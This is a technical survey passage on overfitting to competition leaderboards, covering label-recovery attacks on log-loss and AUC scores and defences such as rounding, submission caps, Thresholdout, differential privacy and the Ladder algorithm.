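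On larger test sets, Whitehill's method recovers a few labels with certainty if the competitor's model is already very good and she knows how many positives there are. Suppose there are 55 positives and 45 negatives, and her AUC is 0.985. Then 37 of the 2,475 positive-negative pairs are in the wrong order. A positive among her seven lowest-ranked cases would put at least 38 pairs in the wrong order, so all seven must be negative. By the same reasoning, her top 17 must all be positive. These labels help her little because her model was already most confident about those cases.

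She also cannot list all the labellings that fit an AUC and look for what they have in common. Whitehill tried this with 16 examples and got a small improvement, but he proved that for any AUC strictly between 0 and 1, the number of matching labellings can grow exponentially with the size of the test set. However, *How Does Knowledge of the AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-truth Labelings?* (2017) shows that adding examples can at first reduce the number of matches.

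Repeated submissions get around the difficulty. According to *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (2020), Whitehill later found a way to deduce every label from at most two AUC scores per example. For 512 labels, this method takes up to 1,024 submissions, about ten times as many as he needed with log-loss.

### Fewer digits, clipping and submission limits

Reporting the score to fewer digits slows the attack but doesn't stop it. The values in the table are calculated, assuming 512 images, three classes, a minimum probability of 10^−15 and an attacker who spaces her losses evenly.

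| Decimals shown | Labels per submission | Submissions needed | Days at five a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 64 | 13 |
| 4 | 6 | 86 | 18 |
| 3 | 4 | 128 | 26 |
| 2 | 2 | 256 | 52 |
| 1 | one half | up to 1,024 | 205 |

When the leaderboard reports scores to one decimal place, the attacker submits a probability of 1/3 for every class on every image except one, where she gives one class the minimum probability. The leaderboard shows 1.2 if that class is correct and 1.1 if it isn't, so two submissions are enough to identify the image's label.

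Whitehill's simulation makes rounding look more effective. Only 512 of the 2,048 images were scored, and the attacker also had to work out which ones. On average she got 94% of the labels right when the score had five decimals, 59% with three and 39% with one, against 33% for guessing. But she always probed four images at a time, and a real attacker would use smaller batches when the score was coarser. The simulation also shows that keeping the public examples secret is weak protection. If an attacker changes her probabilities for one image and the score stays at exactly ln 3, that image is not in the public set.

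Organisers clip extreme probabilities to save competitors from an infinite loss when they give the correct class a probability of zero, as DrivenData's staff explained to Washier in *0's and Logarithmic Loss Metric*. Clipping also limits how far apart an attacker can push the possible scores, but the limit has to be severe to matter. With a minimum probability of 0.01 instead of 10^−15, she could still read six labels per submission if scores were reported to five decimals, and the best possible honest score would rise from 0 to 0.02. With the same minimum and scores reported to two decimals, the attack would take about a thousand submissions.

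Clipping matters more once the organiser adds noise to the scores. An attacker can still tell two labellings apart if their scores differ by at least twice the largest possible error, and without clipping she can make that difference as large as she likes. In simulations by Aggarwal and colleagues, an attacker could still read six labels from a single score despite random errors of up to 1, about as large as the score itself.

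A cap on submissions limits how many labels an attacker can recover. But Whitehill could have finished his attack within even the Zindi fish-pond contest's total cap of 100, and ten submissions at six labels each reveal 12% of a 512-image test set. He also says competitors can easily get round daily limits by registering several accounts. Caps work much better with a large test set, because each label has less effect on the average. With 50,000 images and five decimals, the attacker could read only four labels at a time and would need 12,500 submissions, which would take almost seven years at five a day.

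Withholding the test examples and running submitted models on them doesn't rule out the attack either. In their paper on noisy losses, Aggarwal and colleagues show how to build the chosen probabilities into an ordinary-looking neural network.

### New labels for the final ranking

Ranking competitors on examples that never contributed to a reported score protects the final result better than any of these measures. Kaggle's two-stage contests aim to do this. Organisers release a new test set at the start of the second stage, according to the copy of Kaggle's documentation on Hugging Face.

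The cervical cancer contest's second test set was about four times as large as the first, but it included the 512 old images, and the public leaderboard continued to use only those. Whitehill therefore kept his perfect score for about two weeks. The final ranking, which decided the $100,000 in prizes, used the whole second set, and he dropped to 225th of 848. He had entered a probability of 1/3 for every class on the new images, so his final log-loss must have been about 0.82.

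That is still a respectable rank for someone who had not looked at any of the images. The old labels helped, as he would have scored 1.10 without them. They filled in a quarter of the answers, so a competitor with a real model could have gained by the same proportion, cutting a log-loss of 0.80 on new images to 0.60 overall. As a second check, the rules required a winner to hand over training code that could reproduce the winning predictions. Whitehill suggests that someone might get past this too, by designing a network around the known test labels.

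Other organisers also count public examples in the final score. In *Is the leaderboard test set the final test set?*, DrivenData's staff said that the final score covers the entire test set, of which they generally make a third to a half public. Column headings on a recent AIcrowd leaderboard describe the final scores as private plus public. Under such rules, if half the test set is public, an attacker who recovers those labels cuts her final log-loss roughly in half.

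Recovered labels have some value as training data even when the final ranking uses entirely new examples. In the cervical cancer contest, they would have enlarged the training set by 28%. Whitehill notes that extra data of this kind helps most when the test examples come from a different population than the training examples. MAFAT, the research directorate of Israel's defence ministry, removed this advantage in a contest to tell humans from animals in radar tracks. According to MAFAT's *This is a two-stage competition!*, the organisers released the first-stage labels to everyone, let teams retrain on them, and then accepted at most two submissions on a new test set.

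A test set also stops being new once organisers reuse it across contests, even if no outsider sees the examples. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a contest of abstract visual puzzles. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

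## The reusable holdout: adding noise to every answer

Unlike rounding, random noise weakens the boosting attack, because it hides which random lists really scored above one half. In 2014 and 2015 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman, Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi, Omer Reingold and Aaron Roth worked out how much noise an organiser needs to add, and how many more questions a holdout set can then answer safely. Their paper *The reusable holdout*, published in *Science* in August 2015, presents the best-known version of the idea.

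If the organiser adds bell-curve noise to each score in the earlier attack with 700 random lists and 4,000 public labels, many of the lists that appear better than chance are actually worse than chance, and the lists chosen by the attacker lose most of their small advantage. The table shows the calculated result.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Accuracy of the vote on the public labels |
|---|---|
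| none | 59.3% |
| 1 point | 55.8% |
| 3 points | 52.4% |
| 8 points | 50.9% |

Noise of three points removes about three quarters of the attacker's gain, but it also makes honest competitors' scores less reliable. If one model is a point better than another on the holdout set, the noise puts the two in the wrong order 41% of the time. A competitor could submit the same model nine times and average the scores, which would cut the noise from three points to one, so a guarantee holds only if every repeat is counted as a new query.

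### Thresholdout

The algorithm in the *Science* paper, Thresholdout, needs less noise because it consults the holdout set sparingly. The analyst may do anything she likes with the training data. When she wants to check a model, she sends it to Thresholdout, which holds both data sets and a fixed budget. It handles each query as follows:

1. If the budget is used up, give no answer.
2. Compute the model's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
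3. Compare the difference between the two with a threshold, such as 0.04, plus some random noise.
4. If the difference is smaller, return the training score.
5. If it is larger, return the holdout score with fresh noise added, and reduce the budget by one.

Suppose a model gets 85% on the training set and 83% on the holdout set. Thresholdout will probably return 85%. The analyst could have computed this number herself, so she learns only that the two scores are close. If another model gets 95% and 84%, Thresholdout will probably return something like 83.6%, and the budget shrinks. The gap between 95% and 83.6% shows her that she has overfitted the training set, and she also gets a usable estimate of the model's accuracy.

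If the threshold were fixed at 0.04, an analyst could build a model whose two scores differed by almost exactly that much. A single holdout example would then determine which answer she got. Thresholdout therefore adds noise to the threshold, and it draws new noise after every failed check.

Queries that pass the check barely reduce the holdout set's reliability. Dwork and colleagues prove in the companion paper that the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that fail the check grows more slowly than the square of that size. An analyst who rarely overfits can therefore keep querying the holdout set almost indefinitely.

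The same paper describes a simpler method, SparseValidate, which adds no noise. It answers only yes or no, and stops after a set number B of yes answers. For example, the analyst might ask whether a model's holdout score is more than four points below its training score. The proof counts the possible transcripts, or sequences of answers. With 700 questions and at most ten yes answers, there are about e^50 of them instead of 2^700, so the margin for the final submission on 4,000 labels falls from 24.7 points to 8.2. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also proposes a method that gives only yes-or-no answers, for scientists who want to confirm a hypothesis before publishing it.

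### An experiment on pure noise

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 numerical attributes. The attributes were random and the labels were coin tosses, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

Their simulated analyst is fairly careful. She measures each attribute's correlation with the label on the training set, then on the holdout set. She keeps an attribute only if both correlations have the same sign and exceed 0.01 in absolute value, which is one standard deviation here. She then picks the kept attributes with the strongest training correlations, adds them up using the signs of those correlations, and predicts the label from the sign of the total.

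With 500 attributes and an ordinary holdout set, her classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both data sets, averaged over 100 runs. This happens for the same reason as in the boosting attack. About 5% of the attributes, or 500, pass both checks by luck, and their average correlation on the holdout set is about 0.015. Adding up all 500 gives a calculated accuracy of 63.3%.

The team then repeated the analysis with Thresholdout, using a threshold of 0.04 and noise of 0.01. They report that it prevented overfitting to the holdout set and gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy, although the estimate could be off by up to four points when the training and holdout scores were within four points of each other. A rough calculation shows how Thresholdout produces a valid estimate. For about 98% of the attributes, the two correlations are close enough to pass the check, so Thresholdout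 returns the training value and the analyst effectively chooses attributes using the training data alone. Her 500-attribute classifier then scores about 70% on the training set but close to 50% on the holdout set. That gap is far too wide to pass the check, so Thresholdout reports a figure near 50%.

A method that always returned "50%" would have passed this test too, so the team ran a second one in which 20 of the 10,000 attributes carried a weak signal. Even a perfect combination of those 20 would classify correctly only about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout, and again did not overfit.

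The proof doesn't cover either experiment. The team used less noise and a lower threshold than the theorem requires, and drew the noise from a normal distribution instead of the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution used in the proof. They explain that the theoretical values are "not intended for direct application". Their analyst also followed a fixed procedure, whereas a competitor might look for ways around Thresholdout.

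### Differential privacy

The theory behind these methods comes from work on protecting people whose records are in a database. A hospital might want to publish statistics about its patients without revealing whether any particular person is among them. Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, makes this precise. Let M be a method that takes a data set and gives random answers. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets S and S′ that differ in one example and any set of possible outcomes Z,

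P(M(S) is in Z) ≤ e^ε × P(M(S′) is in Z) + δ

Small values of ε and δ mean that changing one example hardly changes the probability of any outcome. An exact leaderboard score is not differentially private for any ε if δ is below 1. If one of 4,000 labels changes, the score may go from 0.80000 to 0.80025, so a reported score of 0.80025 goes from impossible to certain. If the leaderboard adds Laplace noise with a scale of 0.01, the probability of a given noise value falls by a factor of e for every 0.01 of distance from zero. Moving the true score by 0.00025 then changes the probability of any reported score by a factor of at most e^0.025, or about 2.5%, so the method is (0.025, 0)-differentially private.

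Under this kind of privacy, any new model a competitor computes from the answers is as private as the answers themselves, provided she has no other access to the labels. This holds whether she is clever, careless or malicious. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) points out that older notions of stability lack this property, so they cannot cover an analyst who designs her own questions.

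Privacy also degrades slowly over many answers. In the worst case the ε values add up, but the small leaks partly cancel, and according to Smith the total after k answers is closer to ε times the square root of k. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, 700 answers at 0.025 each give a total of about 0.7, compared with 17.5 if the values simply added up.

Keeping the answers differentially private limits how much a competitor can overfit to the holdout. If one holdout example were replaced with a fresh one before the contest, the probability of the competitor ending up with any particular model would barely change. The original example would then have played no part in the contest, so the model's chance of getting it right would be its true accuracy. In the real contest, that chance is at most e^ε times the true accuracy, plus δ. The same reasoning applies to every holdout example, so when ε and δ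 are small, the public accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by at most about ε + δ on average.

### The transfer theorem

This argument, which some experts already knew, concerns only the average gap. An organiser needs to know that all the answers in a contest are very likely to be accurate at once. Dwork and her co-authors proved the first such result in their 2014 paper. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) improved the result and gave a simpler proof. Under its transfer theorem, if a method's answers are private and close to the exact values on the holdout set, they are very likely to be close to the true values for the whole population, however the analyst chooses her questions.

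The proof uses an imaginary procedure, called the monitor, that has access to the true scores. It takes many independent copies of the contest, each with its own holdout set, and picks the submission with the largest gap between holdout score and true score. If each contest had even a modest chance of producing a badly overfitted submission, the monitor would almost always find one. But the monitor only processes private answers, so its choice is also private, and by the earlier argument the submission it picks cannot be overfitted by much on average. Badly overfitted submissions must therefore be rare in each contest.

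The theorem also explains how much noise to add. Suppose the noise has size σ. Each answer is then wrong by about σ and leaks about 1/(σn), so k answers together leak about sqrt(k)/(σn), which is also the amount of overfitting that the theorem allows. More noise makes the first error larger and the second smaller. The two are equal when

σ ≈ k^(1/4) / sqrt(n)

or, rearranged, when n is about sqrt(k)/σ². The table compares this with the alternatives, using the growth rates that Bassily and colleagues and Smith give. Here a is the error the organiser will accept, and the entries leave out constants and, for the noisy method, logarithmic factors.

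| Questions and answers | Labels needed for k questions | Increase when k goes from 100 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance, exact answers | log k / a² | 2 times |
| Adaptive questions, exact answers | k / a² | 100 times |
| Adaptive questions, new labels for each | k log k / a² | 200 times |
| Adaptive questions, noisy answers | sqrt(k) / a² | 10 times |

In the 2014 paper, the number of labels needed already grew with sqrt(k), but it was divided by a^2.5 instead of a². At an error of two percentage points, the improvement by Bassily and colleagues cuts that number about sevenfold. The square root still stands at a fixed accuracy, and Allouah and Duchi (2026) cite it in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* as the rate at which the number of labels needed grows with k adaptive questions.

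For small errors, it is less clear whether a method can do better than adding noise. Smith reports that any method's error on k questions about n labels must be at least of order sqrt(k)/n, while the noisy method's error is of order k^(1/4)/sqrt(n). With 700 questions and 4,000 labels, these formulas give 0.7 and 8 percentage points. In 2017 he described closing this gap as an open problem, and nobody had yet found a better method.

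The number of rounds also matters. In the boosting attack, the analyst asks hundreds of questions at once and then revises her model, which takes only two rounds. The 2014 paper describes a method that needs a number of labels proportional to the number of rounds times log k, even without information about where each round ends. Only rounds in which the analyst overfits count toward the number of rounds, an idea also used in Thresholdout.

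These formulas describe growth and leave out large constants. *Sampling Without Compromising Accuracy in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) quotes a version of the transfer theorem in which a final error of ten points requires a total ε of 0.0016, several hundred times smaller than the 0.7 in the example above. For 700 queries, a ten-point error and 95% confidence, the Thresholdout guarantee requires about 1.7 million holdout examples, and it holds only until the first query that substantially overfits the training data. At this scale, the simple method that the theory was meant to replace has the better guarantee, because scoring each of the 700 queries on its own fresh examples would take only about 360,000 examples in total.

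### The limit at n² questions

Another method in the 2014 paper can answer a number of adaptive questions that grows nearly exponentially with n. It is far too slow to use because its running time is proportional to the number of possible examples, which is about 10^30 with 100 yes-or-no attributes. The practical noisy method can answer on the order of n² questions at a fixed accuracy, so researchers asked whether a fast method could answer many more.

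Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that no fast method can accurately answer many more than n³ adaptive queries on a sample of size n. Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered the limit to order n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, which matches what the noisy method achieves, apart from logarithmic factors. Both results assume, as much of modern cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

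Both proofs adapt a technique for catching film pirates. A studio gives every customer a copy with a different pattern of hidden marks. Several customers may mix their copies to disguise the source of a pirated version, but if the marks are well designed, the studio can still identify at least one of them. In the proofs, the holdout examples are the customers and the answers are the pirated film. The attacker knows the population of possible examples but not which ones the organiser holds. She asks questions that are true of random groups of examples, and if the answers are accurate, she can eventually identify one member of the holdout set. She excludes it from her later questions and repeats the process. Once she has found nearly all of them, she can easily ask a question on which the method's answer is badly wrong.

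Hardt and Ullman's attacker uses about n² questions to identify each of the n examples in the holdout set, or about n³ in total. Steinke and Ullman's attacker excludes each example it identifies from later questions and continues looking for the rest, which reduces the total to about n².

The cryptographic assumption is needed because a method could in principle learn something from how a question treats examples outside its holdout set. The attacker prevents this by encrypting each question so that the method can read only the parts about its own examples. If the examples have about n² attributes or more, the limit holds without any cryptographic assumption, even for a method with unlimited computing power. If the holdout set is much larger than the number of possible examples, it represents the whole population accurately, so adaptive questions pose no difficulty.

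The limit matters little in practice to a contest organiser. With 4,000 labels, n² is 16 million, and a thousand teams each making five submissions a day would take almost nine years to reach it. The error becomes a problem much sooner. The result matters more for theory. Steinke and Ullman conclude that, in the worst case, a fast method for answering adaptive questions "may as well be differentially private", since giving up privacy would not let it answer substantially more questions.

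### Why competitions seldom use it

In a Google blog post, Hardt (2015) wrote that an organiser could run a leaderboard directly on a reusable holdout. Kaggle instead relied on capping submissions and rounding scores.

Noise is a drawback for a contest, which has to separate close competitors, though a researcher who wants to know whether an effect is real may accept an error of a few points. The formula k^(1/4)/sqrt(n) suggests noise of about eight points for 700 submissions on 4,000 labels, nearly as much as the boosting attack gains without noise. If the organiser wanted to defend only against that attack, the best compromise would be noise of about 2.7 points, because the attacker's remaining gain would then be about as large as the noise. Even this would scramble the order of teams that are a fraction of a point apart.

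Thresholdout's budget causes a different problem, because all the teams share one holdout set and therefore one budget. Each submission that fails the check uses up some of it. A hostile team could submit lookup tables that are perfect on the training data and no better than chance elsewhere, until Thresholdout stopped answering everyone. Separate budgets for each team would prevent this, but the total use of the labels would still be limited, so with a thousand teams each budget would be tiny.

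Thresholdout also does not fit the usual form of a submission. It compares the holdout score with a training score, but a team usually submits only a list of predicted labels, so the organiser has no model to run on the training data. Dwork and her co-authors note that the training set only supplies a first guess at the answer, and that their theorem holds for a guess from any source. A team could therefore state the score it expects, perhaps from cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the team's data and tests on the rest. This might work better than the training score, because many modern models fit their training data almost perfectly and would fail the comparison every time.

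The slower method that can handle vastly more questions would be even harder to adopt. Blum and Hardt point out that it requires the organiser to withhold the test examples as well as the labels, and many contests release the examples.

Organisers also have less need for the reusable holdout than its inventors expected. The 2014 paper cited Kaggle's contests as clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to overfitting, but the later survey of 120 Kaggle competitions found little overfitting. A private leaderboard already protects the prizes from it without adding noise to anyone's score. Only the public ranking still needs protection, and it doesn't require an accurate score for every submission. The Ladder avoids the n² limit by reporting only clear improvements, and Hardt's post recommends it over the reusable holdout for leaderboards because it is more accurate.

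## The Ladder: reporting a score only when it clearly beats the previous best

A leaderboard shows only each team's best score so far, so weaker submissions don't affect a team's place. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt therefore try only to keep the displayed score close to the true score of the best model so far. A simple rule achieves this without random noise, and the number of submissions it can handle grows exponentially with the number of labels.

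### The rule and an example

Scores in this section are error rates, so lower is better. Let R_t be the score on display after submission t. Blum and Hardt define the leaderboard error of a contest with k submissions as

the largest value, for t from 1 to k, of |lowest true error rate among submissions 1 to t − R_t|

If the leaderboard error is 0.02, the displayed score is always within two percentage points of the true error rate of the best model submitted so far. The definition doesn't require competitors to learn anything about the other models.

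The Ladder has one setting, a step size η (the Greek letter eta). The first submission always receives a score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. After that, the organiser handles each submission as follows:

1. Compute its error rate on the public labels.
2. If this is lower than the displayed score by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and display the result.
3. Otherwise, leave the displayed score as it is.

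Here are five invented submissions on 4,000 labels, with a step of 0.01.

| Submission | Error rate on the public labels | Must be below | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24325 | – | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.23400 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.25100 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.22850 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.22100 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The second submission is almost a point better than the first and the third is worse, but the competitor sees 0.24 both times and can't tell which change helped. The fifth is her best model, and the display still shows 0.23. The rule's drawback is that the displayed score can lag behind the best public score by up to one step, but it also prevents someone who submits 700 random lists from finding out which half of them scored above chance.

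The organiser can build a full ranking by running a separate Ladder for each team. Blum and Hardt also describe a more cautious version with one Ladder for each place in the ranking, which doesn't depend on every team having only one account.

### Why few transcripts are possible

Whenever the displayed score changes, it falls by at least one full step. With a step of 0.01 it can therefore change only about 100 times, however long the contest lasts, and the rest of the transcript is repetition. To record a whole transcript, it is enough to list the submissions at which the score changed and the new score each time. Blum and Hardt calculate that this takes at most

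B = (1/η + 2) × log₂(4k/η)

bits. The competitor's next submission depends only on the transcript, so there are at most 2^B submissions she could ever make. As with the yes-or-no answers earlier, the union bound applies to all of them at once. Adding the possible lag of one step gives

P(leaderboard error is above e + η) ≤ exp(−2ne² + (1/η + 2) ln(4k/η) + 1)

A smaller step size η keeps the displayed score closer to the best public score, but it also allows more changes to the display, so there are more possible transcripts and e is larger. The error e is of order sqrt(log(kn)/(ηn)). The two parts of the leaderboard error are about equal when η is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), and the whole error is then of the same order. The number of submissions k appears only inside the logarithm, even though the competitor may design each submission however she likes. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't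 Overfit (2026)* uses a similar count for AI agents that learn only whether each new model is an improvement.

Blum and Hardt prove a lower limit of order sqrt(log k / n) on the error of any rule by imagining k models that are wrong half the time, except for one that is slightly better. The best error shown on an accurate leaderboard would have to drop when the better model arrived, which would identify it. But if its advantage is much smaller than sqrt(log k / n), some of the other models will look just as good on n labels by luck, and no method can reliably pick it out. There is still a gap between this lower limit, which has an exponent of one half, and the Ladder's guarantee, which has an exponent of one third.

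### What the guarantee is worth with 4,000 labels

For 4,000 labels and 700 submissions, the best step size in the theorem is about 0.07, or seven points. This gives only a weak guarantee, that the leaderboard error is at most 21.9 points with 95% confidence. A seven-point step would also make the contest useless, since nearly all the serious teams would share one score. With the one-point step from the example, the error bound rises to 41 points.

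The table compares it with the two margins calculated earlier. All the values are for 4,000 labels and 95% confidence.

| Submissions | Models fixed in advance | Adaptive, a yes or no to each submission | Adaptive, the Ladder with its best step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 points | 9.6 points | 20.4 points |
| 700 | 3.6 points | 24.7 points | 21.9 points |
| 10,000 | 4.0 points | 93.1 points | 23.6 points |

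The theorem's main achievement is that the Ladder's margin hardly grows with the number of submissions. But the margin is too large, and only more labels can reduce it. Because of the exponent of one third, halving the error takes about eight times as many labels, compared with four times for a single fixed model. Guaranteeing a margin of two points for 700 submissions would take about 5.5 million labels. If the organiser scored each submission on its own fresh labels, 9 million would be enough for the same guarantee.

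This weakness comes partly from overcounting the possible sequences of displayed scores. The displayed score can only fall, and counting the falling sequences directly reduces the 21.9 points to about 16. Zheng obtained about 17 points at these sizes for a simplified Ladder, which displays the best score so far, rounded to the nearest step. It drops the margin because rounding does the same job. Zheng still concluded that the method might not be worthwhile, because limiting the leaderboard error to one point would take on the order of a million labels, which might be more useful to competitors as training data. That figure leaves out constants and logarithms. With them, the bound requires about 15 million labels for 700 submissions.

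### Letting the data set the step

An organiser can't easily choose one step size for a whole contest. Early on, teams improve by several points at a time, and near the end by a few hundredths of a point. Blum and Hardt therefore propose a version with no setting to choose. It compares each submission with the best previous one, example by example, and displays the new score if

new error rate < displayed score − s/sqrt(n)

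where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' losses. The organiser rounds the displayed score only to the nearest 1/n, so it is practically exact.

This paired test is more sensitive than a comparison of two overall scores because competing models tend to fail on the same examples. Suppose the labels are yes or no and the two models are about equally good. If their answers differ on 10% of 4,000 examples, s is about 0.32 and the new model must score 0.5 percentage points higher. If they differ on only 1%, the required margin falls to 0.16 points. Two random lists of answers differ on about half of the examples, which raises the margin to 1.1 points.

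For a single comparison between models fixed in advance, the test has a significance level of roughly 0.15, so a model no better than the old one would pass about one time in seven. The theorem doesn't cover this version. Blum and Hardt call their use of the test "primarily heuristic" because a submission designed from earlier scores is not independent of the labels, and because the organiser repeats the test hundreds of times without correcting for the repetition.

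### Two experiments

Blum and Hardt used this heuristic version in both of their experiments. In the first, they ran the boosting attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of them public. They adapted the attack to the Ladder by keeping only the lists that improved the displayed score, since the attacker learns nothing about the others. On the ordinary leaderboard, the final vote scored far above chance, as in the earlier calculation. On the Ladder, its score stayed within the range that the luckiest of k random lists would reach without any attack, about 2.5 points above chance for 700 lists.

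The attack fails because so few lists set a new best score that a vote among them achieves almost nothing. Each new best makes the next one less likely by a constant factor, so only on the order of log k lists ever lower the score. A list must beat the previous best by 1.1 points, and the luckiest list is only 2.5 points better than chance, so after an average start only about two more can set a new best.

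In their second experiment, Blum and Hardt tested whether the Ladder would disrupt an ordinary contest. Kaggle supplied the files from its Photo Quality Prediction contest, in which 200 teams had made 1,830 submissions. The test set had 3,600 public and 8,400 private labels. Blum and Hardt replayed the 1,785 submissions that they could process and recomputed both rankings. The only changes in the top tens were that the sixth and eighth traded places on the private leaderboard, and the fifth, sixth and seventh changed order on the public one.

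These changes are too small to matter. Blum and Hardt compared the top public submission with each of the other nine in the top ten on the private labels. Only those ranked eighth and ninth differed from it significantly after a correction for multiple tests. The contest also had hardly any overfitting for the Ladder to prevent. The 50 leading submissions did slightly worse on the public labels than on the private ones, but the gap was no larger than random splits of the data would produce.

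The replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking, but the evidence that it protects one comes from the attack. The replay also can't show how a contest would go under the Ladder, because the teams designed all 1,785 submissions while seeing Kaggle's full scores. With the Ladder, they would often have seen no change after a small improvement, and might have abandoned a good idea or kept a bad one.

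### Attacks made for the Ladder

The boosting attack was designed for leaderboards that answer every time, so surviving it is a fairly easy test. Zheng found a simple attack on the version with the paired test. The attacker starts with a list that is half yes and half no. In each new submission she swaps one yes with one no, and she keeps the swap if the score improves. Changing two answers out of n makes s/sqrt(n) about 1.4/n, while two corrected mistakes lower the error rate by 2/n, so the improvement passes the test. (One corrected mistake would lower it by 1/n and miss the threshold exactly.)

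About a quarter of the swaps correct two mistakes. With 4,000 labels and 700 submissions, about 175 swaps succeed and correct 350 labels, which raises the public accuracy from 50% to nearly 59%. By this calculation, the attacker does almost as well as the boosting attack on an ordinary leaderboard. If only a third of the examples are public and she doesn't know which, she can change about fifteen answers at a time and still reach between 58% and 59%. The paired test fails because its margin shrinks as the submissions become more alike, and the attacker can make them as alike as she wants. A fixed step of one point would stop her, since swapping two answers could not raise the score that much.

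A fixed step doesn't protect against extra accounts if each team has its own Ladder. An account's first submission always gets a score, so a competitor who registers a new account for every submission gets a score every time, as on an ordinary leaderboard. Zheng extended the theorem to a competitor with M accounts and found that the error bound grows like the cube root of M. With 700 submissions and 4,000 labels, going from one account to ten raises the bound from about 17 points to about 34.

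Zheng nevertheless argued that something like the Ladder is "inevitable". The boosting attack makes it unsafe to score every submission. A second attack makes it unsafe to show exact ranks, even on a leaderboard that hides all scores and counts only each account's best. A competitor submits a random list of answers from one account, changes a single answer, and submits the result from another account. She then takes the better list, changes another answer and submits it from the account that is behind. If that account overtakes the other, the change was right. She can learn all the labels by repeating this, so a safe leaderboard has to show some unequal teams as tied. This is a good argument against exact feedback, but "inevitable" is too strong, because an organiser could add noise instead.

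### Small samples and the bootstrap

Biomedical contests often have data from only a few hundred patients, and their organisers can't collect more. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (2016), Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues tested the Ladder for such contests, using a version of the paired test whose strictness the organiser can set. Several of them had experience with the DREAM contests in biology and medicine.

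Their attack is a form of step-by-step feature selection. The competitor has many measurements, none related to the outcome, and submits one small model for each. The displayed score falls a few times and then stops changing. The model that caused the last fall uses a measurement that happens to fit the public labels well. She adds this measurement to her model, tries each remaining one alongside it, and again keeps the one that caused the last fall.

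In a simulation with 120 samples and 1,000 measurements, the public leaderboard used about 40 of the samples. The score was the mean squared error, scaled so that always predicting the average would give about 1. After ten rounds, the public score had fallen to around 0.4, but the expected score on new data was still close to 1. Chaibub Neto and colleagues saw the same pattern in brain-scan data from 628 people in an Alzheimer's study after shuffling the outcomes. The overfitting grew with each round, and a stricter test reduced it. The Ladder worked well when the competitor made only one pass through the measurements and combined the best ones.

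The attack needs nearly 10,000 submissions for ten rounds with about 1,000 measurements, which would take more than five years at five a day. Chaibub Neto and colleagues assume that the organiser sets no limit. Their result doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives no useful bound for 40 labels, but it does show that the Ladder alone can't replace a cap on submissions when data are scarce.

Their repair, LadderBoot, hides the falls in the score. The organiser draws a bootstrap sample, which is n examples picked at random from the public set with repetition, and computes the model's score on it. The leaderboard displays the average score over b such samples. The organiser draws new samples even when the best model hasn't changed, so the displayed score always moves a little. With b = 10, the noise is about a third as large as the score's sampling error, or 0.2 percentage points for a model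 with a 20% error rate on 4,000 labels. In the simulations, the falls were still visible with 1,000 or even 100 bootstrap samples, but with 10 the attacker had trouble locating them and overfitted much less.

LadderBoot has no proven guarantee. Competitors can average out its noise by submitting repeatedly, so Chaibub Neto and colleagues advise organisers to reject repeated submissions or limit their number. As an illustration, they suggest that a contest that now allows 3 submissions might safely allow 30 with the Ladder or 300 with LadderBoot. They also replaced the paired test with one that works for scores such as correlations, which are not simple averages over examples.

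### The Shaky Ladder

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) introduces the Shaky Ladder, which adds random noise both to the comparison with the previous best and to any new score it displays. This improves the proven bound on leaderboard error from order n^(−1/3) to order n^(−0.4), ignoring logarithmic factors.

The exponent comes from combining the Ladder with differential privacy. By the transfer theorem, if the display changes U times and the noise has size σ, the scores can cause overfitting of about sqrt(U)/(σn). The step must be somewhat larger than the noise, or noise alone would trigger changes, so U is at most about 1/σ. The overfitting is therefore about 1/(σ^1.5 × n), which equals the noise size σ when σ is about n^(−0.4).

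For 4,000 labels, n^(−1/3) is 6.3 points and n^(−0.4) is 3.6 points, but the constant factors matter far more than this difference. With the settings in Hardt's proof, 700 submissions would require a step of about 73 points. He writes that he chose the settings for the proof and that they may not suit practical use.

The same paper shows that the original Ladder can't match this rate. The plain boosting attack stalls because random lists stop setting records, but a competitor can get around that if she knows some of the answers. Suppose she knows the answers to half of the 4,000 public examples. She starts by answering all of those wrong and guesses on the rest. After each record, she corrects enough of the known answers to give the next random list an even chance of beating the displayed score by the required step. She can therefore keep using the Ladder to learn which lists are above chance,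 until she has no more known answers to correct. With a step of one point, she can collect about 35 such lists, and their vote gains a little over two points.

A two-point gain is small, but it scales as the theory predicts. The competitor gets about 1/η useful lists, so her gain is of order sqrt(1/(ηn)), which is n^(−1/3) with the best η. Hardt proves that no rule that displays nearly exact scores can have a smaller order of error, and he counts the Ladder among such rules. Its original version rounds more coarsely than his definition allows, but the attack can use the exact comparison in step 2 instead. In his simulations, noise about three times as large as the natural spread of random scores mostly neutralised the vote. For 4,000 labels, that much noise is 2.4 points, more than many contests could accept.

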